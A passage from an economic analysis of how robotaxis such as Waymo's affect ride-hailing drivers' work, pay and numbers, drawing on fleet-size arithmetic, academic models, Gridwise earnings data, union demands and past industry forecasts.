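where F is the daily cost of owning the car, v the hourly cost of running it, and w the hourly cost of a human driver. The company should keep adding cars until the last one is busy for exactly h hours a day.

To apply the rule, the company has to know how busy each extra car would be. Take an invented city that needs this many cars:

| Hours in the day | Cars needed during those hours |
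|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 800 |
| 4 | 600 |
| 6 | 400 |
| 6 | 300 |
| 4 | 100 |

The company needs a 600th car for eight hours a day, which is enough for the car to pay for itself. It needs a 601st for only four hours, which is not enough, so it should stop at 600. Human drivers meet the remaining demand in the four busiest hours, with 400 working for two of those hours and 200 for the other two. They do 1,200 of the day's 10,600 hours of driving, or 11%.

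Cheaper cars shrink that share quickly:

| Daily cost of owning a robotaxi | Break-even hours | Robotaxis | Human drivers at the peak | Human share of driving hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 15 | 300 | 700 | 40% |
| $200 | 10 | 400 | 600 | 26% |
| $100 | 5 | 600 | 400 | 11% |
| $60 | 3 | 800 | 200 | 4% |
| $30 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

By the same rule, a robotaxi that costs $700 a week to own needs 35 busy hours a week to break even, so a company wouldn't buy one just for Friday and Saturday nights.

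Human drivers lose work first in the quiet hours. Once the company owns a robotaxi, running it costs only $10 an hour, so it makes sense to use every available robotaxi before paying a human driver $30. In the $100 case, human drivers have work for only four hours a day, so nobody could drive full time. This is why Truslow and Higgins (2026), in *Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits*, a paper for the Eno Center, a transport research group, expect robotaxis to do the most harm to the minority of drivers who work full time.

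Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), a policy paper, reports that 61% of Uber's drivers and couriers worldwide work under 20 hours a week on the app. Uber also estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers. At 24 rides a day, a robotaxi gives about 8,800 rides a year, which is the work of just over two full-time drivers, so the four drivers in Uber's estimate must be mostly part-time.

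At the costs estimated earlier for Waymo's Ojai van, owning a robotaxi costs about $160 a day, including cleaning. It would have to be busy for eight hours a day to cost less than a driver at $30 an hour, and human drivers in the invented city would keep between 11% and 26% of the driving. Austin is far from that point, since Sacra estimates that Waymo provides 20% of Uber's rides there. Human drivers still do most of the work in Austin mainly because there are few robotaxis, and peak demand will matter more once there are many.

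A company with no human drivers would buy more cars. Waymo's own app has no drivers to send when its cars are full, so it loses a fare for each car it is short. If a busy car takes in $40 an hour, the $100 car pays for itself after 3.3 busy hours instead of five, and the company would own 800 cars in the invented city. It would still be 200 cars short for two hours a day and would have to raise fares or turn riders away. Similarly, Uber reports that robotaxi-only services in San Francisco had waits at least 25% longer than its own and too few riders in the quiet hours.

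### What else could shrink the human share

Companies can flatten peaks in demand by charging more at busy times. In the robotaxi demand model in Platform Aeronaut's blog post *AV Rideshare Fleet Sizing*, the best fleet is slightly too small to meet peak demand, and the gap between peak and off-peak fares is larger than a service with human drivers needs. In the invented city, spreading the evening rush so that 800 cars were busy for five hours instead of four would justify another 200 robotaxis and cut human drivers' share from 11% to 4%.

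Robotaxis can also earn money in quiet hours. Uber could use them to deliver food, according to Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026). If deliveries brought in $20 a day after running costs, a car that costs $100 a day would need only four busy hours of rides to break even.

Privately owned self-driving cars could weaken the peak argument more. An owner who already needs a car could rent it out for a few hours at a time, as Tesla plans to allow from 2027. The platform would then have extra cars at busy times without buying them or paying drivers. *To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) reports that Americans spend an average of 58.6 minutes a day travelling by vehicle, so most cars are parked nearly all day.

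It is unclear how many of those cars would be free when demand peaks. Li and Zardini's model includes the risk that a car does not return when its owner needs it, but it holds demand constant through the day. Commuters want their cars during the morning rush, while many cars sit at home on Saturday night. Private cars might therefore replace human drivers during weekend peaks but leave them some of the weekday peaks.

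Drivers may want more than $30 an hour to log on for only two hours. At $50 an hour, the $100 robotaxi breaks even after 2.5 hours, and the company would buy 800 cars instead of 600.

### A platform that has to keep its drivers

The fleet-size rule assumes that human drivers will be available whenever the company wants them. Gao's (2024) doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Human-Technology Interaction*, drops that assumption. One chapter sets out the model behind Castro, Gao and Martin's New York simulation.

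In the model, one platform owns a number of robotaxis and decides which requests go to them and which to human drivers. Riders who don't get a car immediately give up. Drivers join or leave until their average hourly earnings equal what they could make elsewhere:

drivers' share of the fare × fares from human-driven trips per hour = outside hourly pay × number of drivers

If drivers keep a large enough share of the fare, adding robotaxis affects service in three stages. At first, the platform sends requests to robotaxis before human drivers because it keeps the whole fare on robotaxi trips. Each new robotaxi then causes more than one human driver to leave, so fewer riders get a car. Eventually, losing more drivers would cost the platform more than it saves by favoring robotaxis, so it gives drivers enough trips that each new robotaxi replaces exactly one of them, and service stops getting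 worse. Once the last driver has left, every additional robotaxi improves service.

Gao also worked out when the platform would replace all its drivers. It does so if the cost of owning a robotaxi, per hour in service, is no more than

r × (A − c − (1 − g) × H) / (g × H)

Here r is the hourly pay drivers could earn elsewhere, A and H are the hourly fares for robotaxis and human-driven cars, c is the hourly cost of running a robotaxi, and g is the drivers' share of the fare. The New York simulation used $33 for r and 75% for g. With fares of $75 an hour for both kinds of car and a robotaxi running cost of $10 an hour, the limit is about $27 an hour.

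A robotaxi that costs $100 a day to own costs only about $4 an hour, far below the limit, so the platform in Gao's model would end up with no human drivers. Under the fleet-size rule, they would still do 11% of the driving. The results differ because average demand in Gao's model is the same at every hour, so cars have no regular quiet periods. In that model, the platform keeps human drivers only while robotaxis are expensive or it has too few of them. Daily peaks in demand are a separate reason to keep human drivers.

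The New York simulation adds real streets, waiting times and riders who choose between the two kinds of car. Without robotaxis, about 14,000 drivers served 90.2% of requests. With 8,000 robotaxis, nearly all the drivers left and the share of requests served fell to 68.7%. It fell by about 8 percentage points in Times Square and 31 in Central Harlem. In another version, described by UCLA Anderson Review, 9,000 robotaxis and no human drivers served 84% of requests, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

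Gao tested other assumptions, and some reversed the result. When drivers kept only half the fare, so few worked that only 47% of requests got a car before robotaxis joined the fleet. Adding robotaxis raised that share by 18 percentage points. It also improved service when robotaxis cost $60 an hour to run or when riders strongly disliked them.

The biggest limits are the two-hour midday window, which excludes the evening peak, and the lack of a competitor. In a real city, riders who couldn't get an Uber would open Lyft, so a platform that let service fall by a fifth would lose customers as well as trips.

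Castro and Frazelle (2024), in *Getting Out of Your Own Way*, found that raising drivers' pay can reduce the number who work, because the platform buys more robotaxis. The fleet-size rule gives the same result. When a human driver costs $40 an hour, the break-even point for the $100 car falls from five busy hours to 3.3. Uber makes a similar argument against tying drivers' protections to fares, a policy it has a financial reason to oppose.

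Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Workers When Workers Are Strategic*, found that robotaxis can also raise drivers' pay and the number of drivers. Human drivers choose where to wait based on the fares they expect, which may not suit the network. By controlling where robotaxis go, a platform can influence where drivers wait and waste less of their time. This gain sometimes outweighs the loss from replacing drivers, depending on what robotaxis cost and how the platform divides trips.

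### When robotaxis compete with Uber

Waymo mostly competes with Uber rather than supplying it with cars. In *Evolution of Ride Services*, Noh, Tunca and Xu modelled competition between a platform that relies on independent drivers and a company that owns its robotaxis. In larger markets, the platform often had a larger market share, higher profits, shorter waits and higher fares, even if its costs were higher.

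Human drivers give a ride-hailing platform flexibility. It can attract more of them by giving them a larger share of each fare, while a robotaxi company has to buy cars, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026). In a price war, both lose revenue, but the robotaxi company also has to pay for its fleet.

Riders may not benefit when a robotaxi company competes with a ride-hailing platform that uses human drivers. Lower fares attract more riders, but the total number of cars can fall because the platform's drivers earn less and some leave, which makes waits longer. If riders are impatient and the robotaxi company's costs are high, its arrival can leave society worse off.

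San Francisco fits most of the model's predictions. Uber has the larger share and shorter waits there. But the model predicts that the platform charges more, and Uber's fares there were lower than Waymo's last winter. The fare prediction fits Los Angeles, where Waymo was cheaper.

Tunca told WTOP, a Washington radio station, that the platform keeps its advantage unless robotaxi fares fall to about half of ride-hailing fares. He thought such a drop was unlikely within five to ten years, which seems too confident. Waymo's cost per ride, estimated earlier at $11 before engineering costs, is already a little over half of a $20 fare, and cheaper cars would lower that cost.

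Competition affects fares too. *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) models a city with a fixed number of robotaxis, a flexible number of human drivers and uncertain demand. It compares four markets, which differ in whether robotaxis and human drivers share one app and whether there is one robotaxi supplier or several.

In the model, cheaper cars guaranteed lower fares only when robotaxis and human drivers shared an app. Fares were higher than with human drivers alone if the apps were separate, one company supplied all the robotaxis, and drivers were quick to leave. Splitting riders between two apps makes each network sparser, so cars travel farther to pick them up. Before Tesla arrived, most cities where Waymo had its own app resembled the model's worst case, but competition between robotaxi companies should make that case less likely.

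### Who owns the robotaxis

Gao's platform owns its robotaxis, so it wants to keep them busy. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber sends out cars supplied by Waymo, so its incentives may differ. *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms* compares four arrangements: a platform open to both a robotaxi supplier and human drivers, a robotaxi-only service run by the supplier, a platform that leases robotaxis, and a single company that does everything.

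Robotaxis that share a platform with human drivers risk being underused, whatever the arrangement, because the platform has to give drivers enough trips to keep them. The problem can be especially severe on an open platform, where the robotaxi supplier pays for idle cars while the platform benefits from keeping its drivers. A contract that commits the platform to using the robotaxis a certain amount is the remedy.

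If Uber promises a robotaxi partner 20 rides per car per day, the risk of falling demand shifts to human drivers. Suppose robotaxis provide 40 of every 100 rides and total demand falls by a fifth. If robotaxis keep their 40 rides, human drivers go from 60 rides to 40, a loss of a third.

### How service could get worse outside the robotaxi zone

Drivers who serve the suburbs often earn part of their income downtown, so robotaxis that operate only downtown can still reduce suburban service. A platform earns more by putting its robotaxis in the busiest areas, as the model in *Regulating Transportation Network Companies with a Mixture of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) shows. Human drivers then get fewer downtown trips, their hourly pay falls, and some quit. That leaves fewer cars in the suburbs, so waits get longer and riders give up, which further reduces the remaining drivers' trips.

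Suppose 1,000 drivers give 2,000 rides an hour, 1,200 of them downtown. If robotaxis take half of the downtown rides, the remaining 1,400 rides can support only 700 drivers at the old pay.

If 40% of drivers are free at any moment, the number of free cars drops from 400 to 280. The distance to the nearest car rises roughly with the square root of the area each free car covers, so it increases by about 20%. A five-minute wait becomes six. Each driver then loses about two minutes an hour to longer pick-ups, or 3% of working time. That might push out another 20 or so drivers, so the spiral slows quickly.

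The spiral is more dangerous where waits are already long. A 15-minute wait would become 18 minutes, and more riders would cancel. The platform can stop the spiral by taking a smaller fee on suburban trips or by giving human drivers more downtown trips, but both reduce its profit. A robotaxi company with its own app has no reason to do either, because the drivers work for its rivals.

### Trips and tasks that still need a person

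Some trips remain with human drivers because robotaxis can't do them yet. In Austin, Uber's service initially covered only 37 square miles, and a human driver had to take anyone going outside that area, to the airport or onto a highway, as Uber's Andrew Macdonald explained in IBTimes UK's *Uber's Robotaxis Are 99% Busier Than Human Drivers*. By September 2026 the zone covered about 150 square miles. Other limits will last longer:

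| Trips robotaxis don't reliably serve | Main obstacle | Likely to last? |
|---|---|---|
| Suburbs of large cities | Mapping, permits and too few cars | No |
| Freeways and some airports | Permits and software faults | No, but pauses may recur |
| Cities without a driverless law, such as New York | Legislation | Until the law changes |
| Severe weather and power cuts | Software, roads and traffic lights | Partly |
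| Small towns | Too few rides to pay for a depot | Probably for many years |
| Riders who need physical help | Nobody in the car | Yes, unless companies send an attendant |

Uber serves more than 8,000 American cities and towns and expects most of them to be unsuitable for robotaxis for the foreseeable future. Its 20 largest cities provide only about 30% of its US bookings, but that figure counts only trips that start and end within the city limits. Many of the other bookings are in suburbs, which Waymo has already begun to serve in several areas, so less of Uber's market is protected from robotaxis than the figure suggests.

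Small towns are harder for robotaxis to serve. One depot worker on duty around the clock at $30 an hour costs $720 a day, which adds about $7 to each car's daily cost in a fleet of 100 but $72 in a fleet of ten. In the smaller fleet, a car that otherwise costs $100 a day would need 8.6 busy hours a day instead of five, in a town where demand may be low for most of the day.

Companies may also need human drivers when bad weather takes robotaxis off the road. During the winter storms of January 2026, Uber's partners asked it to withdraw their robotaxis in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas, and Uber reports that riders noticed no difference. Human drivers could fill the gap because they were still giving most of the rides. In the hypothetical city with 600 robotaxis, a storm at the busiest time would leave 400 drivers to do the work of 1,000 cars. Higher fares would bring some former drivers back for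 the day, but only if they still had suitable cars and active accounts.

In the last group of trips, passengers need drivers to do more than drive. Some older people need an arm to lean on, and some wheelchair users need someone to fold the chair and put it in the boot. In an Uber robotaxi, passengers fit their own child seats and close the boot themselves, according to Uber's rider help page, *The future just pulled up*. Better software won't remove the need for this help. A company could send an attendant in the car, but that would bring back much of the labour cost.

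Leah Kaplan, a George Washington University doctoral student who worked on a study of driverless taxis, argues that removing the driver divides the work among new roles. Her examples in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) include remote operators, customer support staff, maintenance workers and people who deal with incidents. These jobs don't replace the help drivers give at the kerb, and they may not go to former drivers. Uber expects them to absorb only a minority of the drivers who lose work.

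## What has happened to drivers' pay, hours and numbers

Drivers in the cities where Waymo operates lost some work and hourly pay in 2025. By mid-2026, San Francisco drivers were earning more per quarter than two years earlier, while Los Angeles drivers were working less and earning less. Nobody has yet worked out how much of either change robotaxis caused.

### How lost trips turn into lost drivers

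When robotaxis take some of a platform's trips, nobody is laid off. Drivers get fewer offers and wait longer unpaid, some log on less or quit, and the platform recruits fewer new ones. These steps affect different figures, which two equations connect:

hourly pay = trips per hour × pay per trip

quarterly pay = hourly pay × hours worked in the quarter

US drivers averaged $24.41 an hour and $15.78 a trip in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*. That works out to about 1.55 trips an hour. If robotaxis reduced trips per hour by 10%, platforms would have to pay drivers 11% more per trip to keep hourly pay the same.

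Hourly pay can also recover because some drivers have left, so drivers may have lost work even in a robotaxi city where pay has risen.

### Pay and trips in the robotaxi cities

Most of the evidence comes from Gridwise, which makes an app that drivers use to track their trips and earnings. It has published three comparisons of robotaxi cities with the country as a whole. In the earliest, covering July 2024 to July 2025, hourly pay fell in all four cities studied while rising 1% nationwide.

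| City | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay, fourth quarter 2024 to fourth quarter 2025 | Platform fee rate, second quarter 2024 to second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| Austin | −5.3% | No fall reported | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | Not in the study | No fall reported | −28.7% |
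| Nationwide | +1.0% | +1.8% | +6.9% |

Longer waits do not explain all of the 2025 losses. Utilization, the share of a driver's working time spent with a passenger, fell 8.6% in Los Angeles and 3.1% in San Francisco, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, an article on a blog for drivers. The national fall was 2.9%, close to San Francisco's. In Austin and Phoenix, utilization rose slightly but drivers still earned less, so they must have earned less for each hour with a passenger.

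Platforms were also cutting incentives, the extra payments that encourage drivers to work. Incentive pay per trip fell 47% nationwide and more than 64% in Los Angeles and Phoenix. But incentives averaged only 41 cents a trip across the robotaxi cities in mid-2024, so a 64% cut costs a driver about 26 cents a trip. That is roughly 2% of pay, less than half of the fall in pay in either city.

Gridwise's February 2026 report compares the fourth quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024 and adds Atlanta to the robotaxi cities. Trips per hour fell 5.3% in the five robotaxi cities and 2.6% nationwide. The 2.7-point difference amounts to about 1.7 fewer trips a week, or about $26, for a driver working 40 hours at 1.55 trips an hour. The decline was much larger in Los Angeles, at almost 10%, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*.

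Hourly pay in Los Angeles fell only 3.7%, so drivers there must have earned about 7% more per trip. The business site Quartz reports that pay per trip rose in most of the robotaxi cities, while hourly base pay, which excludes tips and incentives, fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Quartz overstates when it writes that drivers in every robotaxi city spend more of their shifts waiting, because The Rideshare Guy mentions modest gains in utilization in Austin and Phoenix.

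### Why San Francisco and Los Angeles came apart

The latest comparison, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, covers the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Its main measure is the platform fee rate, the share of the fare that the platform keeps. The median rate fell 17.6% in the five robotaxi cities and rose 6.9% in the rest of the country. The median fee per trip fell from $2.61 to $2.25 in the robotaxi cities and rose to $3.54 elsewhere.

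San Francisco had by far the largest cut in platform fees, from a median of $3.10 a trip to $1.64, while the median fare stayed at $16.95. If the whole $1.46 went to drivers, their part of a typical fare rose from $13.85 to $15.31, or 11%. This is a rough estimate, because medians do not add up exactly and some of the fare goes to taxes and insurance. Gridwise found that San Francisco drivers earned 16% more per quarter than two years earlier, so they probably also worked longer hours or completed more trips.

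Another possibility is that the less active drivers left. If five drivers earn $2,000 a quarter and five earn $10,000, the average is $6,000. If two of the low earners quit, the average rises 17% to $7,000, although nobody earns more. Only tracking the same drivers over time can rule this out, and drivers who stop working soon disappear from an app's averages.

Los Angeles drivers' hours and total pay have both fallen since Waymo arrived, Tidmarsh reported for the public radio station LAist. Uber's fares had also fallen there, and the platforms' fee rate fell only 3.3%, so lower fees did little to make up for lower fares. For example, on a $20 fare with a 20% fee, the driver gets $16. If the fare drops to $18 and the fee rate falls by 3.3%, as in Los Angeles, the driver gets about $14.50 and bears almost three-quarters of the cut. If the fee rate falls by 46%, as in San Francisco, the driver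 gets slightly more than $16 and loses nothing.

Platforms also changed how they pay drivers in the robotaxi cities. Gridwise, which counts bonuses and incentives separately, found that average incentive pay fell from 41 to 18 cents a trip while bonuses rose from 50 cents to $1.43. The net increase was 70 cents a trip, or about $43 a week for a driver who gives 62 trips. Drivers cannot rely on that money as they can on a higher base rate, because a platform can withdraw a bonus at any time.

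### A weak 2025 and a strong 2026

The Gridwise reports seem to conflict partly because they cover different stages of a national fall and recovery in pay. Solo (2026), another app that tracks gig workers' earnings, found that average hourly pay for ride-hailing and food delivery combined fell 3.3% across 17 metropolitan areas in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it was 6.1% above the 2025 level. Hourly pay for ride-hailing alone was up 7%, to $23.15. Gridwise likewise found that national hourly pay rose 7.3% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to its highest level in seven years.

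Pay rose in 16 of Solo's 17 areas, including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Atlanta and Miami, all of which had robotaxis. Miami's ride-hailing drivers had the biggest gain, from $17.22 to $22.27 an hour, just as Waymo was starting there. Some of that gain is seasonal, because Miami is busiest in winter. Denver was the only area where pay fell, and most of the drop came in 2025, before Waymo carried any riders there.

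Higher costs offset part of drivers' 2026 pay increase. Petrol averaged $3.10 a gallon in 2025 and reached $3.84 in March 2026. Solo calculates that a full-time worker driving 25,000 miles a year would earn about $2,140 more but spend $660 more on fuel, leaving about $1,475. Car costs also rose 15% and insurance premiums 10%. For someone who had been spending $6,000 on the car and $3,000 on insurance, those increases add another $1,200 in costs.

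From the first period in the table to the second, the gap in hourly pay between San Francisco and the rest of the country narrowed from 7.9 points to 3.5. In Phoenix it narrowed from 4.8 to 2.2, and in Los Angeles it stayed between 5 and 6. Waymo's weekly rides grew by at least half between spring and winter 2025, so these gaps should have widened if Waymo were the main cause of drivers' losses. The two periods overlap, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that drivers' losses rise in step with robotaxi rides.

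Drivers themselves report much larger losses. Some experienced drivers in Austin told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had fallen 30–40% in a year, and almost all of those interviewed blamed Waymo. Waymo then had only about 100 cars in the city, which gave 17,500 rides a week at 25 rides a day each. If the area's roughly 2.5 million people take ride-hailing trips at the national rate, that is about 4% of their trips. Drivers who worked mainly in the small robotaxi zone may have lost far more than the average, but robotaxis cannot have cut the typical Austin driver's pay by a third.

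### Other causes of the same changes

Gridwise warns that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each city. Those other changes can be large. App-booked trips starting in Manhattan fell 6.1% between January 2025 and January 2026, while those starting in Brooklyn rose 9.4%, according to the *License Pause Report* (2026) from NYC TLC, the city's taxi regulator. No robotaxi service was operating in New York, but self-driving cars were on Manhattan's streets. A researcher who knew only that the cars were there and that trips had fallen could easily have wrongly blamed the cars for the drop.

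Lower insurance costs are another possible cause. Uber told investors in 2025 that legal changes in California, Georgia and Nevada would reduce its insurance costs, and that it would use hundreds of millions of dollars in savings to attract more US riders in 2026 (Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*). Three of Gridwise's five robotaxi cities are in California or Georgia, including San Francisco and Atlanta, where platform fees fell most.

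Cheaper insurance probably helped Uber afford lower fees in those cities, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for them. Los Angeles has the same state insurance rules as San Francisco, and its fee rate barely moved. Gridwise also lists falling insurance costs among the likely reasons that platform fees rose nationwide, so San Francisco's fees might have risen too without other pressure. Competition from Waymo better explains such a large cut in one city, though a local shortage of drivers would have had the same effect.

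In Los Angeles, Waymo is big enough to have caused most of the fall in trips per hour. The University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center found that 5% of Los Angeles County residents had used a robotaxi in the past year, and 28% had used a service with a driver. Waymo had about 15% of the area's ride-hailing spending in June 2026. If half of its rides would otherwise have gone to human drivers, those drivers had lost about 8% of their trips. Trips per hour fell almost 10% in Los Angeles and 2.6% nationally, a similar gap of about 7 points. This comparison is approximate because Waymo's share was measured half a year after the fall in trips per hour and may not cover the whole area where those drivers work.

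### How many drivers there are

Uber does not publish driver counts by city, and its worldwide total is almost useless for measuring displacement. If 20,000 drivers had quit in the robotaxi cities, the total of 9.4 million drivers and couriers that Uber announced in late 2025 would have been only 0.2% lower.

In November 2026 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told analysts that the company was cutting incentives for riders and spending the money on drivers. He said that fuel prices and a shortage of drivers had slowed growth in several international markets, according to the Austrian news report *Fahrermangel und Benzinpreise belasten Uber* (trend.at, 2026). *Uber's labor crash* (Doctorow, 2026) quotes Khosrowshahi's remark that supply was "not keeping pace with strong consumer demand" and argues that low pay has finally driven workers away.

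Some countries may have a shortage of drivers, but that isn't evidence that drivers in Los Angeles or Phoenix have plenty of work. Pay is a better sign of conditions in the United States. Gridwise found that bonus pay there rose 18% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and incentives not tied to single trips rose 56%. Platforms don't usually raise such payments when they have more drivers than they need.

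Uber is deliberately recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, where its app dispatches Waymo's cars. Khosrowshahi told *Fast Company* in June 2026 that this was partly to protect existing drivers' earnings. He also told a podcast that drivers in those cities were "making more money", according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*.

When many drivers leave each year, a platform can shrink its workforce quickly by recruiting fewer new ones. If it has 1,000 drivers and half quit each year, it has to recruit 500 a year to keep the number steady. If it recruits only 250 a year, it has 750 drivers after one year and 625 after two, and the number eventually settles at 500. The drivers who remain may earn as much as before, or more. The people who lose out are those who would otherwise have become drivers, and surveys of drivers' pay don't include them.

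### Taxi drivers after Uber arrived

Uber itself once displaced drivers, and what followed is much better documented. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) used US tax records from 2010 to 2016 to follow self-employed taxi and limousine drivers. It tracked whether people who were already driving before Uber arrived left the industry, and what they earned. Uber reached two metropolitan areas in 2011 and 70 by the end of 2014, so the study could compare areas Uber had entered with those it had not.

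Low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to quit after Uber arrived, while high earners mostly stayed. Both groups lost earnings in cities that didn't limit the number of taxis, but the losses were smaller or absent in cities that did.

The number of self-employed drivers in the industry still more than tripled between 2013 and 2016, and by 2019 it was more than six times the 2013 figure. Many of them drove only a little. Newcomers earned an average of $7,190 after expenses in 2011 and $2,110 in 2016. By 2016, three-quarters of newcomers also had wages from another job, up from about half in 2013. Because average earnings include these newcomers, they greatly overstate the losses of the taxi drivers who were there first, while the total number of drivers doesn't show those losses.

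Abraham and colleagues criticise an earlier study of Uber's effect, by Berger, Chen and Frey, because its figures for all drivers combined people who were driving before Uber came with people who joined afterwards. Gridwise's and Solo's averages have a similar weakness.

Expenses took up almost 80% of what new drivers received in 2016, an average of $8,360 out of $10,460. If fares had fallen 10% while drivers covered the same distance, they would have lost half their profit. The tax allowance for mileage is generous, so actual costs were probably lower and the effect less severe. Even so, a modest fall in fares can make driving hardly worthwhile.

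If ride-hailing follows the same pattern, casual drivers will leave first and full-time drivers will stay and earn less. The comparison is limited, however, because taxi drivers could switch to Uber, which needed many more drivers, whereas robotaxis create no new driving work. Abraham and colleagues also found that people who had lost other jobs became much more likely to start driving once Uber was available. Fewer openings for drivers would therefore also hurt people who have never driven for an app, when they need the money.

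### What a sound study of robotaxis would compare

No published study seems to have measured the effect of robotaxis on drivers with comparable care. The basic calculation is simple:

effect = change where robotaxis opened − change in similar places without them

Gridwise's February 2026 report allows a crude comparison. Trips per hour fell 5.3% in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta and 2.6% nationally, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. The national average is a weak comparison because it includes small towns, while these are all large cities, and because fares, demand and state rules were changing differently in each city. A better comparison would match each city with others that had similar trends before robotaxis arrived.

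Researchers would also have to follow individual drivers, including those who quit, and count their work on every app, since someone who gets fewer trips from Uber may spend more hours on Lyft. Comparing the city with neighbouring suburbs would understate the harm, even though they share the same weather, events and insurance rules. Drivers who leave the robotaxi zone compete for trips in those suburbs, so pay falls there too.

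Waymo's openings on different dates would help a study measure its effect on drivers, as Uber's did in the taxi study, and so would its sudden stops. When Waymo left the freeways in May 2026, human drivers should have gained trips on airport routes, then lost them when it returned in late July. Waymo's California rides were about 42,000 a week lower in July and August than in April. If half of those rides went back to human drivers, Uber and Lyft gained about 21,000 rides a week in a state where they provide about 6 million a week. That is too little to see in statewide totals, so a study would have to look at the routes and hours affected. Uber and Lyft have the trip records to do this. The freeway ban that began in November 2026 offers a second test.

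### What drivers and their unions want

Many of drivers' complaints are unrelated to robotaxis. Uber and Lyft drivers in California who were trying to form a union in June 2026 complained of low pay, rising fuel prices and the platforms' secrecy about how they set pay (Buhl 2026, *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push*). In an informal 2025 poll by The Rideshare Guy, a blog about driving for apps, a third of respondents were worried about robotaxis. The poll drew more than 1,000 votes, but the blog's readers are probably more alert to the threat than most drivers.

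Drivers in Atlanta have campaigned more directly against robotaxis. They held a rally in July 2026 and circulated a petition to regulate Waymo (95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026)). The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members report lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo arrived in June 2025. Its evidence is anecdotes and screenshots of earnings that members share in a WhatsApp group, and it has no combined figures. Liza Ramsey, who spoke for the union before the city council, told Axios that higher fuel, insurance and repair costs could also play a role.

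The union wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on every robotaxi ride to pay for a "driver transition fund" offering training and grants. It also wants the authorities to ban robotaxi pickups at the airport, cap the number of robotaxis and require companies to report more data.

The $1 fee would raise little for each person affected. At the national average of 1.55 trips an hour, a driver working 2,000 hours gives about 3,100 rides a year, fewer than the 4,000 that Pueyo assumed. If every robotaxi ride replaced one by a human driver, the fee would raise $3,100 a year for each full-time job lost. If only half of robotaxi rides did so, it would raise $6,200. At $24.41 an hour, the same driver takes in about $48,800 a year before expenses. The fund could pay for a training course, but it could not replace a driver's income for long.

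Waymo has offered to create a support fund of $20 million. About 8,400 full-time drivers, each giving 3,100 rides a year, would be needed to match Waymo's current number of rides. If half of those rides replaced human-driven ones, the fund would come to a one-time payment of about $4,800 for each full-time job lost. Most of the people affected drive part time, so each would get less. Uber also supports a transition plan for displaced workers.

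The airport ban would protect a dependable source of trips. A cap on robotaxis would do more, because it would limit the total loss. In the taxi study, taxi drivers fared better in cities that had capped the number of taxis, but those caps did not limit Uber cars, the newer service, so the study is not evidence that capping robotaxis would work. Atlanta may not have the power to impose either measure, since Georgia law broadly permits self-driving vehicles and some of the union's demands need state action.

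Waymo plans to launch its own app in Atlanta in early 2028. Once it does, Uber will no longer be able to protect human drivers' share of trips when riders book directly with Waymo.

### Former drivers in the depots

Some former drivers now inspect, clean and charge robotaxis and check their tyres at Waymo's Nashville depot, which Lyft runs. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) summarises Business Insider's interviews with two of them. Chauncy Thompson strongly prefers the new job, partly for its regular hours. Jonathan Baines, who drove for Lyft for more than ten years, misses talking to passengers but likes the new work better and expects it to lead to other jobs in the industry. Lyft arranged the interviews, so the two men may not be typical.

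Robotaxi depots employ few people. Waymo's largest, at 80,000 square feet, will have about 70 full-time workers. Waymo and Lyft planned to open another Nashville depot in October 2026 and fill half of its jobs with former drivers. If every six cars need one worker's shift a day, 70 people working five days a week could look after about 300 robotaxis. Those cars would give 2.2 million rides a year, about as many as 700 full-time drivers. If half of those rides would not otherwise have gone to a human driver, the cars would replace the work of about 350 drivers. Filling half of the 70 jobs with former drivers would employ 35 of them.

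## Forecasts of driver replacement and how earlier ones turned out

In 2016, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Human drivers still provide about 99% of US ride-hailing trips. In newer forecasts, robotaxis reach half the market around 2041 or later. Most of the forecasters have money at stake.

### Company targets from 2016 to 2021

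| Forecast | Due | What happened | Amount achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides driverless | 2021 | Almost none were | About 0% |
| Lyft: 1 billion autonomous rides a year | 2025 | Waymo, the largest US operator, gave 15 million | 1.5% |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars giving 1 million trips a day | About 2022 | About 71,000 trips a day in March 2026 | 7%, four years late |
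| Waymo, 2018: up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans | No date | About 4,000 cars of all makes in October 2026 | Under 7% |
| Tesla, 2019: more than 1 million robotaxis | 2020 | None in 2020, about 1,300 in use in December 2026 | 0.1%, six years late |
| Cruise: $1 billion in revenue | 2025 | General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024 | About 0% |
| Cruise, 2021: at least 1 million cars | 2030 | 950 driverless cars when it stopped in 2023 | 0.1% |

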